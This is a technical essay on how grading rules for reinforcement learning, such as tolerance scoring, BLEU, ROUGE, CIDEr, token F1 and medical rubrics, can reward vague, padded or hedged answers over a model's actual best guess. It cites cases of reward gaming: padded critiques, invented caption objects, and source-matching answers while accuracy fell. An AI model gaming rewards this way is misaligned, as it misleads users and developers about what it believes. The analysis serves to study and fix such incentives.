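A more practical rule accepts any answer within a small tolerance of the truth. The best report is then the midpoint of the most probable interval of that width, and for most ordinary beliefs this midpoint approaches the mode as the tolerance shrinks. Textbooks often state this convergence without conditions, but Bassett and Deride (2016) give a counterexample in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*. Their density has a sharp peak of height 1 at zero and flat-topped bumps starting at 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each bump is about half as wide as the last, and their heights of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on approach 1 without reaching it.

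If the accepted interval is 0.01 wide, the density averages about 0.93 across the sharp peak at zero and 0.98 on the bump at 6, so the best report is just above 6. If the interval is 0.001 wide, the best report is just above 9. As the interval shrinks, the best report moves further from the mode at zero. This belief is contrived, with infinitely many bumps whose heights approach the peak's. The problem can't arise for a continuous density that stays at least some fixed amount below its peak everywhere except near the mode.

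Limited data cause problems for less exotic beliefs. Dearborn and Frongillo, following a simulation by Heinrich, drew 10,000 values from a distribution with a narrow peak near −2 and a slightly lower, broader peak near 2. They found the report that would have earned the most on those draws, and repeated the process 1,000 times. With a tolerance of 0.5, that report was nearer the lower peak every time. The lower peak is broad enough that about 20% of the probability lies within 0.5 of it, compared with about 18% for the higher peak.

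With a tolerance of 0.1, the higher peak has the larger share, but the report was nearer to it in only 447 trials. With a tolerance of 0.001, it was nearer in 431, and even the best-scoring report was within the tolerance of no more than about 0.2% of the draws. Reinforcement learning also works from a limited number of graded answers, so a tolerance small enough to make the mode the best report in theory may give too little reward for a model to find the mode.

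### Choosing what a numerical question asks for

Years come in whole numbers, so exact-match reward still works for the bridge question. For a quantity measured much more finely than the model can predict it, exact matches are too rare to be useful, and the grader has to accept a range of answers. One way is to round both the report and the truth, say to the nearest ten. The grader then elicits the most probable rounded value.

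The best report can depend on whether the grader rounds answers or accepts any answer within a set distance of the truth. Suppose a model gives 14 and 16 a probability of 30% each, and 31 a probability of 40%. If the grader rounds both the answer and the truth to the nearest ten before comparing them, the best report is 30. If it accepts any answer within 1 of the truth, the best report is 15, which earns credit 60% of the time.

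The scale on which the grader measures closeness can matter even more. Gneiting cites a proposal to count survival predictions for patients as accurate if they are within a factor of two, so a prediction of 2 months is accurate if the patient lives between 1 and 4 months. Suppose a model believes a patient's risk of dying will stay constant, with an average survival of 12 months. If the grader accepts errors of up to one month, the best report is 1 month, which earns credit about 15% of the time. If it accepts predictions within a factor of two, the best report is about 11 months, which earns credit about 47% of the time.

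The model's "most probable" survival time depends on the scale, so it doesn't settle which report is honest. For the same belief, the density peaks at zero on a scale of months and at 12 months on a logarithmic scale. A single number can count as the honest answer only if the question specifies a range, an average or some other summary.

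## Rewards for resembling a reference text: BLEU, ROUGE and embeddings

Written answers, like finely measured quantities, rarely match a reference exactly. Even two good translators almost never translate a paragraph in the same words. Developers therefore often reward a model's text for resembling a reference text, such as a human translation, a human summary or a reply from a stronger model.

### From two texts to one number

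BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores a candidate text by the *n-grams* (runs of n consecutive words) it has in common with a reference. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU calculates the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. If the candidate is shorter than the reference, BLEU penalises it by multiplying this mean by exp(1 − r/c), where r and c are the numbers of words in the reference and the candidate.

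ROUGE, a family of measures for summaries, instead calculates the share of the reference that appears in the candidate. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Suppose the reference is "Anna Weir said the bridge would open to traffic in June 1890". The two measures give these scores:

| Candidate | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
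| The same sentence, with "1900" instead of "1890" | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| The same sentence, with "Ward" instead of "Weir" | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| The same sentence, with "would not open" | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| "According to Anna Weir, the bridge would start carrying traffic in June 1890" | 0.32 | 0.75 |

Only the last sentence is accurate, and it scores lowest on both measures. The negated sentence gets a perfect ROUGE-L score because it contains every word of the reference in the same order. Many developers use a version of ROUGE-L that also penalises extra words, but the negated sentence would still score 0.96.

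Embedding measures give paraphrases more credit than BLEU and ROUGE do. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and is 1 if they point the same way. BERTScore computes a vector for each word in its context, pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained on human ratings to score a text against a reference.

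Even embedding-based measures may barely penalise a factual error. A wrong date or name appears in much the same contexts as the right one, and a negated sentence keeps its topic and most of its words. Cosine similarity also tends to be high for any two texts of the same kind. *Shaping Explanations* (2025), which trains a model to write explanations, corrects for this by subtracting a text's similarity to an average explanation from its score. It then multiplies the result by four so that it falls roughly between 0 and 1, which means the differences must have spanned only about 0.25.

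### When a vague sentence scores best

Suppose a model must say in one sentence why a minister resigned. It gives a 40% probability to a sentence blaming a tax scandal, 35% to one blaming illness and 25% to one blaming a quarrel with the prime minister. Any two of these sentences have a similarity of 0.4. A vaguer sentence, "The minister resigned in difficult circumstances", has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the three.

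A sentence that blames the scandal earns 1 when it is the reference and 0.4 otherwise, for an average of 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.64. The other two specific sentences average 0.61 and 0.55. The vague sentence always earns 0.70, so it has the highest average reward.

A specific sentence with probability p earns p + 0.4(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 0.70 only if p is above one half. This agrees with the one-half rule for distances, since these similarities obey the triangle inequality. If the vague sentence had a similarity of only 0.6 to the others, a specific sentence would need a probability of one third to match it. The most likely of three sentences always has at least that probability, so the vague sentence would never score higher. Whether a similarity reward favours vague answers therefore depends on how much closer a vague text is to each possible reference than the references are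 to one another, which a developer can measure before training.

The kind of hedging that gets rewarded also depends on the formula. BLEU's penalty for short texts would cut the score of "The minister resigned" by about 95% against a twelve-word reference, but would not affect a vague sentence of twelve or more words. A metric like ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference the answer covers, encourages the model to hedge differently, by mentioning all three causes.

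*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to criticise answers, with part of its reward based on how closely its critiques resembled human ones. When the reward measured only how many of the human points it covered, the model wrote far too many critiques, and its benchmark results fell. A later version of the reward also penalised critiques that matched no human critique. After long training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, which raised its similarity reward while its reward for correct judgements declined. These results show that the model padded its output, but they don't show what it believed about the answers it was judging.

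### Choosing the most typical text

Engineers sometimes look for the best report deliberately, using *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which chooses the output with the highest expected similarity to the possible references, given the model's probabilities. ("Risk" is the statistician's term for expected loss.) Nobody can list every possible text, so engineers usually sample a few dozen from the model, score each by its average similarity to the rest, and keep the highest-scoring one.

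Suppose that 20 samples about the minister contain the scandal sentence eight times, illness six times, the quarrel five times and the vague sentence once. The scandal sentence has an average similarity of 0.64 to the other 19 samples, and the vague sentence has 0.70, so the method chooses the vague sentence although the model wrote it only once. Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* that the method would amount to a majority vote if the similarity measure were exact match. The scandal sentence would then win.

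In translation, choosing the typical text instead of the most probable one can bring a model's report closer to its belief about what happened. Suppose a model gives a probability of 14% to each of six wordings that all say a ship sank, and 16% to a single sentence that says it docked. The most probable text says the ship docked, although the model is 84% sure that it sank. If the six wordings have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and 0.3 to the docking sentence, each of them earns about 0.75 on average, while the docking sentence earns 0.41. The similarity measure works roughly like a grader that counts all six wordings as the same answer.

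Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, asked how much the method loses by using samples. They compared the text it selects with the ideal one, judging both by their expected similarity to what people would write. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

3√(log(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d log d) + 2W.

Here n is the number of samples, d is the number of values in each embedding, and W measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of human writers. The first term halves when the number of samples quadruples. The last term doesn't shrink, so more sampling can't make up for a poor model. The proof requires the similarity measure to be an inner product of embeddings, which is true of BERTScore but not of COMET.

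The bound explains the direction of the effect better than its size. With embeddings of 768 values, a common length, the second term alone exceeds 1 until n reaches about 2,600. Since no loss can be larger than 1, the theorem gives no guarantee for the few dozen samples that engineers normally use. It also concerns resemblance to human texts, so it would hold equally well if the people who wrote them were vague or wrong.

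### Replies that fall into groups

A typical text is less useful when the acceptable outputs are of different kinds. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps dropping its connection. The prompt asks for either a list of repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. The standard method, using BLEURT to measure similarity, picked a reply that resembled everything else in the sample but broke the instruction by offering both some steps and a line to send to the shop.

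To measure the problem, they took 3,000 dialogues and instructions and had OLMo 2, an open language model, write 25 replies of each of several kinds. A dialogue might have 25 questions, 25 statements, 25 requests and 25 offers. Other sets varied the emotion or layout of the reply. The chosen reply was also the most typical of its own kind in only 36.3% of cases with BERTScore and 48.3% with BLEURT. In the rest, similarity to other kinds of reply had changed the choice. The replies in this test differed in form and purpose, so the figures don't measure how often the method blurs competing factual claims.

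Eikema and colleagues tried three repairs. The first treats any similarity below a cut-off as zero, the second sorts the replies into clusters and chooses within the largest, and the third gives more weight to comparisons between replies of the same kind. The second and third raised the BERTScore figure by 37 and 39 percentage points, while the cut-off raised it by only 12. On the single-turn part of MT-Bench, a set of 80 test conversations, the cut-off did best, raising the share of wins against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0%. That gain is about eleven questions, as judged by a small language model. On two other tests, the cut-off did slightly worse than the standard method.

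A cut-off can also strengthen the incentive to be vague. In the minister example, a cut-off of 0.5 would reduce the scandal sentence's score from 0.64 to 0.40 and leave the vague sentence at 0.70. Only a cut-off above 0.7 would remove the vague sentence's advantage.

### Training a model towards its own consensus

Minimum Bayes risk decoding is slow because the model has to write dozens of texts to deliver one. In *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to write the typical text on the first attempt, using GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. They reward each text by its average BLEURT similarity to the texts sampled for the same prompt, so training needs no reference texts.

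They tested two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on translation from English into Japanese, Chinese and German. Averaged over the six model-language pairs, the COMET score rose from 0.616 to 0.719, slightly above the 0.711 that minimum Bayes risk decoding achieved. A variant that drops two of GRPO's scaling steps reached 0.748. Random rewards gave 0.638, so the training procedure alone accounts for little of the gain. On one-sentence news summaries, Llama's ROUGE score rose from 0.362 to 0.410, and Mistral's from 0.231 to 0.247.

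The method also raised accuracy on a Japanese test of social bias, from 42.6% to 49.0% for Llama and from 26.8% to 34.4% for Mistral. Each question has three options, so Mistral's final score was close to chance. The right answer is "unknown" when a question doesn't contain enough information. The overall accuracy doesn't show whether the models learned to recognise those questions or just said "unknown" more often.

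This reward does not depend on the truth. If the measure gives identical texts a similarity of 1, a model that always wrote the same sentence would earn the maximum, whatever the sentence said. The result of training therefore depends on where the model starts. If it began with the beliefs in the minister example and occasionally wrote the vague sentence, the first updates would favour that sentence, and each update would make it more typical of the model's answers.

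Ichihara and colleagues observed Llama's outputs converging. They sampled several translations of each of 32 English texts at different stages of training. The quality scores for each text's translations varied less as training went on, with most of the decline between steps 1,000 and 4,000 of about 8,200, while average quality improved. The change was smaller for summaries. Such convergence makes it harder to infer a model's beliefs by counting how often it gives each answer.

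### What captioning models learned from CIDEr

Image captioning has the longest record of training on text similarity. Its standard reward, CIDEr, compares a caption's n-grams with those of about five human captions of the same image and gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the collection. Developers usually train a model to imitate human captions first, then use reinforcement learning to raise its CIDEr score.

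In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) counted how often captions mention an object that is not in the picture. They compared five models before and after the second stage.

| Model | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | Captions with an invented object before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
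| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

After CIDEr training, all five models had higher CIDEr scores, but three of them invented more objects. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) later reported the same pattern. For one picture of a woman on the phone, "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scored 0.87 although there was no bench, while "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored 0.54. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalise invented objects enough. The result also depends on how a model searches for its final caption. With a simpler search, Att2In's rate after CIDEr training was 10.8%, the same as before it.

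When a caption mentions a bench that isn't in the image, the model could be misreporting, if it had evidence that there was no bench, or making an honest mistake. Rohrbach and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict objects from each image, but its predictions are not the captioning model's beliefs.

In *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022) found that CIDEr training made captions more generic. They show a CIDEr-trained model giving four different pictures the same caption. They also compared three CIDEr-trained models with versions that had only imitated human captions. Across 5,000 test images, CIDEr training reduced the number of different words from 689 to 445 in the first model, 878 to 577 in the second and 935 to 753 in the third. Its effect on how well captions identified their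 images was less consistent. A search program given a caption ranked the right image first 16.3% of the time instead of 19.0% for the first model, but the rate changed by less than a percentage point for the other two.

*Fine-Grained Image Captioning with Global-Local Discriminative Objective* (2020) attributes the smaller vocabulary to the reward, which it says encourages frequent phrases at the expense of more precise ones. Honda and colleagues attribute it to sampling, because a model rarely generates rare words and so is rarely rewarded for them, and training then makes them rarer still. This could happen even if the reward favoured precise captions.

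Honda and colleagues' own results suggest that the reward contributes as well. Human captions, each scored against the other human captions of the same image, averaged 88.4 on CIDEr, while the best-scoring of the three models averaged 127.7. When they briefly retrained that model to use rarer words, its CIDEr score fell to 103.1. People who compared captions for 50 images found the new ones more informative and just as correct, but CIDEr training would have pushed the model back towards its old captions because those scored higher.

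### BLEU and embeddings as rewards for language models

Recent experiments with larger models have produced better results. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first checked how often BLEU gives the higher score to the chatbot reply that a human judge preferred. With five reference replies from strong models, BLEU matched the human choice 74.2% of the time. A reward model, a network that learns to predict human preferences, matched it 76.7% of the time, and choosing the longer reply matched it 65.1%.

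They then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, using BLEU as the reward. The average score of the largest Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 34.3 to 44.6 on four tests of instruction following. Training with the reward model instead raised it to 45.9, and training to imitate the reference replies raised it to 40.0. On a set of 1,000 prompts, BERTScore did about as well as BLEU.

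Chang and colleagues also measured the factual accuracy of the Qwen model's replies. A program split each reply into claims and checked them against web searches. The table gives the number of claims per reply and the share that the searches supported.

| Test questions | Imitation | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (current facts) | 4.2 claims, 57.2% | 9.2 claims, 56.0% | 6.7 claims, 63.9% |
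| LongFact (long factual answers) | 42 claims, 82.6% | 44 claims, 81.6% | 50 claims, 84.9% |
| AskHistorians (history) | 29 claims, 48.4% | 30 claims, 45.0% | 30 claims, 49.4% |

The BLEU-trained model had the highest share of supported claims on all three sets. Saying less doesn't explain this result, except in the comparison with the model trained on a reward model on FreshQA. The BLEU-trained model also refused fewer requests than the other two. This is evidence against a general drift into vagueness under BLEU. One possible reason is that a vague sentence shares few runs of three or four words with any particular reference, so it earns little reward. Because the comparison leaves out the original model, it doesn't establish whether BLEU training made the answers more accurate or only reduced their accuracy less than the alternatives did.

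The studies by Chang et al. and Ichihara et al., and the captioning studies by Rohrbach et al. and Honda et al., found changes in accuracy, vocabulary and variety. None of them measured a model's beliefs separately from its text, so their results don't show whether a model wrote something other than what it thought most likely.

Learned similarity measures can also reward changes that lower scores on other measures. For comparison with their consensus method, Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral on BLEURT similarity to the reference summaries. Llama's scores rose on both BLEURT and ROUGE. Mistral's BLEURT score rose from 0.641 to 0.726, the highest of any method they tried, but its ROUGE score fell from 0.230 to 0.167. Since ROUGE misses good paraphrases, the lower ROUGE score alone doesn't prove that the summaries got worse.

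Some developers subtract a text's similarity to an average text from its reward, which could discourage generic texts. *Shaping Explanations* does this, as does *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which trains a model to write statements of a group's shared view that keep their meaning even when someone has planted hostile instructions in the input. The second paper uses the average of 3,000 statements. In the minister example, the scandal sentence would become the best report only if the vague sentence's similarity to the average text exceeded the scandal sentence's by more than 0.06. An average over many topics may not create that gap, because a sentence can be vague about why a minister resigned and still be unlike typical sentences on other topics.

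## Word-overlap F1 and the training of search agents

For short answers, developers more often use *token F1*, which also counts shared words. It is a common reward for *search agents*, which are language models that send queries to a search engine, read the passages it returns, search again if necessary, and answer with a name, a date or a short phrase. These answers often match a reference exactly, so exact-match reward is a practical alternative, and several groups have trained the same model separately with each reward.

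F1 combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

Graders usually ignore capitals, punctuation and articles. If the reference is "John Quincy Adams" and the answer is "John Adams", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

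### Which answers F1 favours

Suppose every possible answer to a question is a different single word. A list of n answers that includes the right one has a precision of 1/n and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2/(n + 1). A model that gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% scores 0.50 on average if it names only the most likely one. If it lists the top two, it scores 2/3 whenever either is right, which averages 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.533. Listing all three always scores 0.50, so listing two gives the highest average score.

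Adding an answer to a list of n answers raises the expected score if the new answer's probability is greater than the list's combined probability divided by n + 1. For example, a second answer is worth adding if it is more than half as likely as the first. A model with ten equally likely answers does best to list all ten, which gives an expected score of 0.18, compared with 0.10 for listing only one.

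The one-half rule for distances does not hold for F1. With beliefs of 55% and 45%, listing both answers earns 0.67, while naming only the more likely one earns 0.55. The rule fails because it needs the triangle inequality, which F1 violates. The two answers are a full point apart, but the list is only a third of a point from each. No list can earn more than two thirds, so a single answer is sure to beat every list only if its probability is above two thirds.

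The wording of the list also affects the score. "Lyon or Porto" has three words, so it scores only 0.5 when one of the cities is right. If Lyon has a 50% probability and Porto 30%, the phrase scores 0.40 on average, less than the 0.50 for naming Lyon alone. F1 therefore favours a bare list over the ordinary phrase that would show a reader the model is unsure.

Shared words can also change which single name has the highest expected score. Suppose a question asks which American president wrote a letter, and a model assigns probabilities of 40% to Thomas Jefferson, 30% to John Adams and 30% to his son John Quincy Adams. "Thomas Jefferson" shares no words with the other names, so its expected score is 0.40. "John Adams" scores 1 if it is right and 0.8 if the son wrote the letter, for an expected score of 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54. The similarity of the names doesn't help a historian who needs to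 know which man it was. Running two names together, as "Thomas Jefferson John Adams", scores even higher, about 0.64 on average. A reader can see that this answer contains two names, but "John Adams" alone looks like the model's best guess, even though the model considers Jefferson more likely.

### Three comparisons with exact match

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, compared the two rewards and found F1 much better. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found F1 worse. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, used a much smaller model and also found F1 better. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of test answers that exactly matched a reference, averaged over the test sets.

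| Study | Model and parameters | Training questions | Exact-match reward | F1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 36.3% | 53.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | 42.2% | 39.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | 29.7% | 28.8% |
| Jayadas and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | MuSiQue | 27.1% | 30.5% |

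If F1 training had mainly taught a model to hedge, the model should score higher on F1 and lower on exact match than one trained on exact match. None of the comparisons shows that pattern. In the experiments by Song and Jayadas, the F1-trained models did better on both measures. In Xu's, they did worse on both. The larger model's average F1 was 0.471 after F1 training and 0.496 after exact-match training. So the differences in the table seem to come mostly from how well each training run worked, though a general gain or loss in ability could still mask some hedging.

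Most of the gap Song and colleagues found comes from two of their three test sets. On HotpotQA, exact-match training reached 55.0% and F1 training 58.0%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the figures were 29.0% and 55.4%, and on Bamboogle, which was not in the training data, 24.8% and 45.6%. Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict for open-ended questions. However, their exact-match reward was either +1 or −1, while their F1 reward ranged from 0 to 1, and both deducted 2 for bad formatting. The difference in scale doesn't affect which answer is best, but it makes formatting count for less relative to correctness in the exact-match run. Jayadas and colleagues also point out that the comparison used a single run per reward.

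Jayadas and colleagues trained their small model three times with each reward. They suggest that exact match gave it too little to learn from. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing about correctness from a question when all its attempts, five in this case, earn the same reward. Early in training, about 5% of attempts were exactly right. At that rate, all five attempts would fail on at least about 77% of questions, and exact match would score them all zero. F1 can still give an answer that shares a word with the reference a higher score than one that shares none. However, the researchers did not record how often all five scores were equal, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

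The size of the effect is also uncertain. The F1 run scored higher in all three pairs, by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 percentage points, but each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test questions, which can create differences of a point or two by luck. The exact-match run that was furthest behind was also still improving. Its best score rose from 24.9% by step 180 to 31.8% by step 310, though the matching F1 run had reached 35.2% by then.

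### Runs that end without an answer

In Xu and colleagues' F1 runs, the overall score dropped sharply at some point in training because the model stopped giving answers. The answers it did give stayed about as accurate as before. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the scoring, which gives zero to both missing and wrong answers, so the model could avoid the effort of answering without a penalty.

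Under F1, as under exact match, a guess scores higher on average than no answer, so a model that stops answering has moved away from its best report, and the incentive to hedge doesn't explain the change. The model also hadn't learned to withhold the answers it was least sure of, since that should have raised the accuracy of the rest. Exact match also gives zero to both missing and wrong answers, so that tie alone can't explain why F1 was the less stable reward.

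They fixed the problem by subtracting 0.1 from the F1 reward when the model didn't search and another 0.1 when it didn't answer. The larger model then scored 42.9% on exact match and the smaller one 32.1%, both better than with plain exact-match reward. They didn't test an exact-match reward with the same deductions, so the result shows that the deductions fixed F1 training, but not that F1 is a better reward than exact match when both include the deductions.

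In Jayadas and colleagues' experiments, on the four test sets whose questions need several searches, 22.8% of attempts ended without a scorable answer after exact-match training, compared with 12.7% after F1 training. A third reward, which used F1 but gave any properly formatted attempt at least 0.1, reduced this to 5.0%. Among finished attempts that used two searches, accuracy was highest after exact-match training, at 38.6%, against 37.8% for F1 and 34.1% for F1 with the 0.1 minimum. The three models finished different sets of questions, so these accuracies aren't a fair test of answer quality, but they suggest that exact-match training did worse overall mainly because the model ran out of room before answering.

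*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a third case, in which a search agent trained on F1 alone made many redundant searches and collapsed by about step 600. An agent that was also rewarded for its search behaviour did not collapse under the same conditions. Non-answering and collapse have appeared under both exact match and F1, and small changes to the reward reduced them, so they are better attributed to unstable training or missing penalties than to credit for nearly correct answers.

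### A reward that rose while accuracy fell

Verma also reports a run in which the training reward stood at about 0.50 while exact match on held-out questions fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000. This doesn't show that F1 caused the drop, because F1 was only one of five terms in the reward. The reward also added a bonus when the words of the answer appeared in the retrieved passages, and subtracted points for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. These four other terms applied whether or not the answer was right.

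By step 1,000 the model scored about 88% on the passage measure and made about one search per question. According to Verma, it had learned to write tidy answers that looked well supported by its sources, without answering more questions correctly. The book also describes the model as searching a lot, which is hard to reconcile with one search per question. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, with answers growing until they hit the length limit. Doubling the limit only delayed the collapse to step 1,416.

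A bonus of this kind can make a misreport optimal even without F1's partial credit. Suppose a model remembers an answer that it considers 50% likely, while the passages contain a different one that it considers 40% likely. If the two share no words, a bonus of more than 0.1 for using the passage's words gives the less likely answer the higher expected reward. But Verma didn't measure the model's beliefs, so the wrong answers could equally have been honest mistakes by a model that had become worse at searching.

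To fix this, Verma multiplied the four extra terms by a factor that is zero when F1 is zero and grows as F1 rises. According to the book, the model then stopped raising its reward at the expense of accuracy. It is less clear how much accuracy improved, because many of the early evaluations used about 36 questions per test set, and two later evaluations of the best agent, with 500 questions per set, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Most of F1's own incentive to list several answers also remains, since a list with one correct name still has a fairly high F1.

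### Long answers and lists

Models follow the incentive to hedge most closely when the reward does not penalise extra words. Song and colleagues tried a reward that gave credit whenever the reference answer appeared anywhere in the model's answer. The model often wrote long answers that included the right one among irrelevant material.

*ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with a reward it calls exact match. The model wrote excessively long answers to raise its chance of including the correct one. A strict match would reject an answer with extra words, so the check must have accepted any answer that contained the reference. The paper gives no figures for this preliminary result. The researchers switched to F1, which lowers the score for extra words.

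Recall has the same weakness, since a list that includes the reference earns full credit however long it is. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MASKSEARCH*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on recall, and its answers filled up with irrelevant information. They then added a length penalty:

reward = recall − 0.2 × log₂(answer length / (8 × reference length)),

where the logarithm counts as zero if it is negative and as 4 if it is larger. The penalty starts only when the answer is more than eight times as long as the reference, so a model can list eight one-word answers to a one-word question for free. Beyond that point, each doubling of length costs 0.2, up to a maximum of 0.8. An endless answer that included the reference would still earn 0.2, more than a short wrong one.

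The penalty made the answers much shorter, but Wu and colleagues observed that the model still raised its score by listing possibilities within the limit. This change in how the model hedged once extra words were penalised is the closest match to the prediction in any of the search-agent studies. Results improved when a larger Qwen model judged each answer simply right or wrong. Training with that reward beat training with plain recall by 34.71 points and with penalised recall by 19.48. A Qwen model of the same size as the training judge also marked the test answers, which probably inflated the score of the model trained with that judge, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

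### Are the extra words hedges?

F1 penalizes extra words, so it should encourage them less than recall does. Two of the studies report enough to check this. They give both how often an answer matched the reference exactly and how often it contained the reference, and the difference is the share of answers that were right except for some extra text.

| Study and training reward | Exact matches | Answers containing the reference | Share of those with extra text |
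|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues: exact match | 36.3% | 39.7% | 9% |
| Song and colleagues: F1 | 53.0% | 60.6% | 13% |
| Song and colleagues: contains the reference | 50.5% | 59.5% | 15% |
| Jayadas and colleagues: exact match | 27.1% | 30.0% | 10% |
| Jayadas and colleagues: F1 | 30.5% | 37.0% | 18% |

In both studies, extra text was more common after F1 training than after exact-match training. Xu and colleagues also found that answers were about 18% longer on average under F1 early in their runs, before any collapse. All three differences are in the direction we would expect from the incentive to hedge.

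The longer answers of F1-trained models also have an explanation that doesn't involve misreporting. A model can be certain who the person is without knowing how the reference words the name. Suppose it is sure the answer is John Adams, but gives a 40% chance that the reference reads "Adams", 30% that it reads "John Adams" and 30% that it reads "President John Adams". Exact match favours "Adams", with an expected reward of 0.40. Under F1, "John Adams" has an expected reward of about 0.81 and "Adams" 0.75. The F1-trained model would therefore write the longer answer, though both answers report the same belief.

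A researcher could separate this from hedging by reading the answers and counting how many different people, places or dates each one names, which a word count doesn't show. Wu and colleagues did this informally when they noticed the lists. For answers that give a single wrong name, like "John Adams" in the Jefferson example, a researcher would also have to measure the model's probabilities. The F1 formula then gives a testable prediction for one-word answers: a fully trained model should add a second answer only when it considers that answer more than half as likely as the first. None of these studies measured beliefs, so it is still unknown whether training on F1 has led any search agent to name an answer it considers less likely.

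## Rubric grading and answers that cover several possibilities

Many questions need a longer answer than a name or a date. Developers often grade such answers with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a second language model checks one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early paper on training with rubrics, sorts criteria into essential points, important points, optional extras and pitfalls (common mistakes). Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 appear to use rubric-like criteria to train models or prepare data.

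The usual reward is the weighted share of the criteria that a reply meets:

R = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ / (sum of the positive weights).

Here sᵢ is 1 if the grader decides that the reply meets criterion i, and 0 otherwise. A criterion that describes a mistake has a negative weight, and a total below zero counts as zero.

In one training question from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical answers, someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident asks what the cause could be. The question's rubric has 32 criteria whose weights total 233. Suppose a model replies, "Whiplash is common after a crash and is the likeliest cause. Go to hospital at once if you feel faint or your abdomen becomes hard." The reply earns 7 points for describing whiplash as a common injury, 10 for listing urgent warning signs and 9 for not presenting one diagnosis as certain. If it meets no other criteria,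 its reward is 26/233, or about 0.11.

If the reply left out the warning signs, it would lose 10 points. It could regain 8 by stating that the pain followed the accident, which the patient already knows. The two statements are worth nearly the same number of points, although only the warning signs might save the patient's life.

### When another diagnosis is worth naming

Suppose a patient has abdominal pain, and a model gives appendicitis a probability of 50%, a kidney stone 30% and an ovarian cyst 20%. The rubric awards c points if the reply names the true condition and deducts w points for each wrong one. Naming a condition with probability p then changes the expected score by

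p · c − (1 − p) · w,

which is positive when p is greater than w/(c + w). The table shows the average points from the diagnoses when c is 5.

| Deduction for each wrong condition | Probability needed to name a condition | Name the likeliest | Name the top two | Name all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | Above 17% | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Above 29% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
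| 3 | Above 37.5% | 1.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 |

This rubric deducts nothing for naming a wrong condition, so the model can raise its expected score by naming every condition that has any chance of being right. F1 at least lowers the score for extra words.

No single deduction ensures that naming only the most probable condition is always the best answer. With a deduction of 3, a model with beliefs of 45%, 40% and 15% gets the highest expected score by naming the first two conditions, and a model that gives four conditions 25% each does best by naming none. With this deduction, the rubric rewards listing exactly the conditions above the 37.5% threshold, which is an honest answer if the question asks for every condition with at least that probability.

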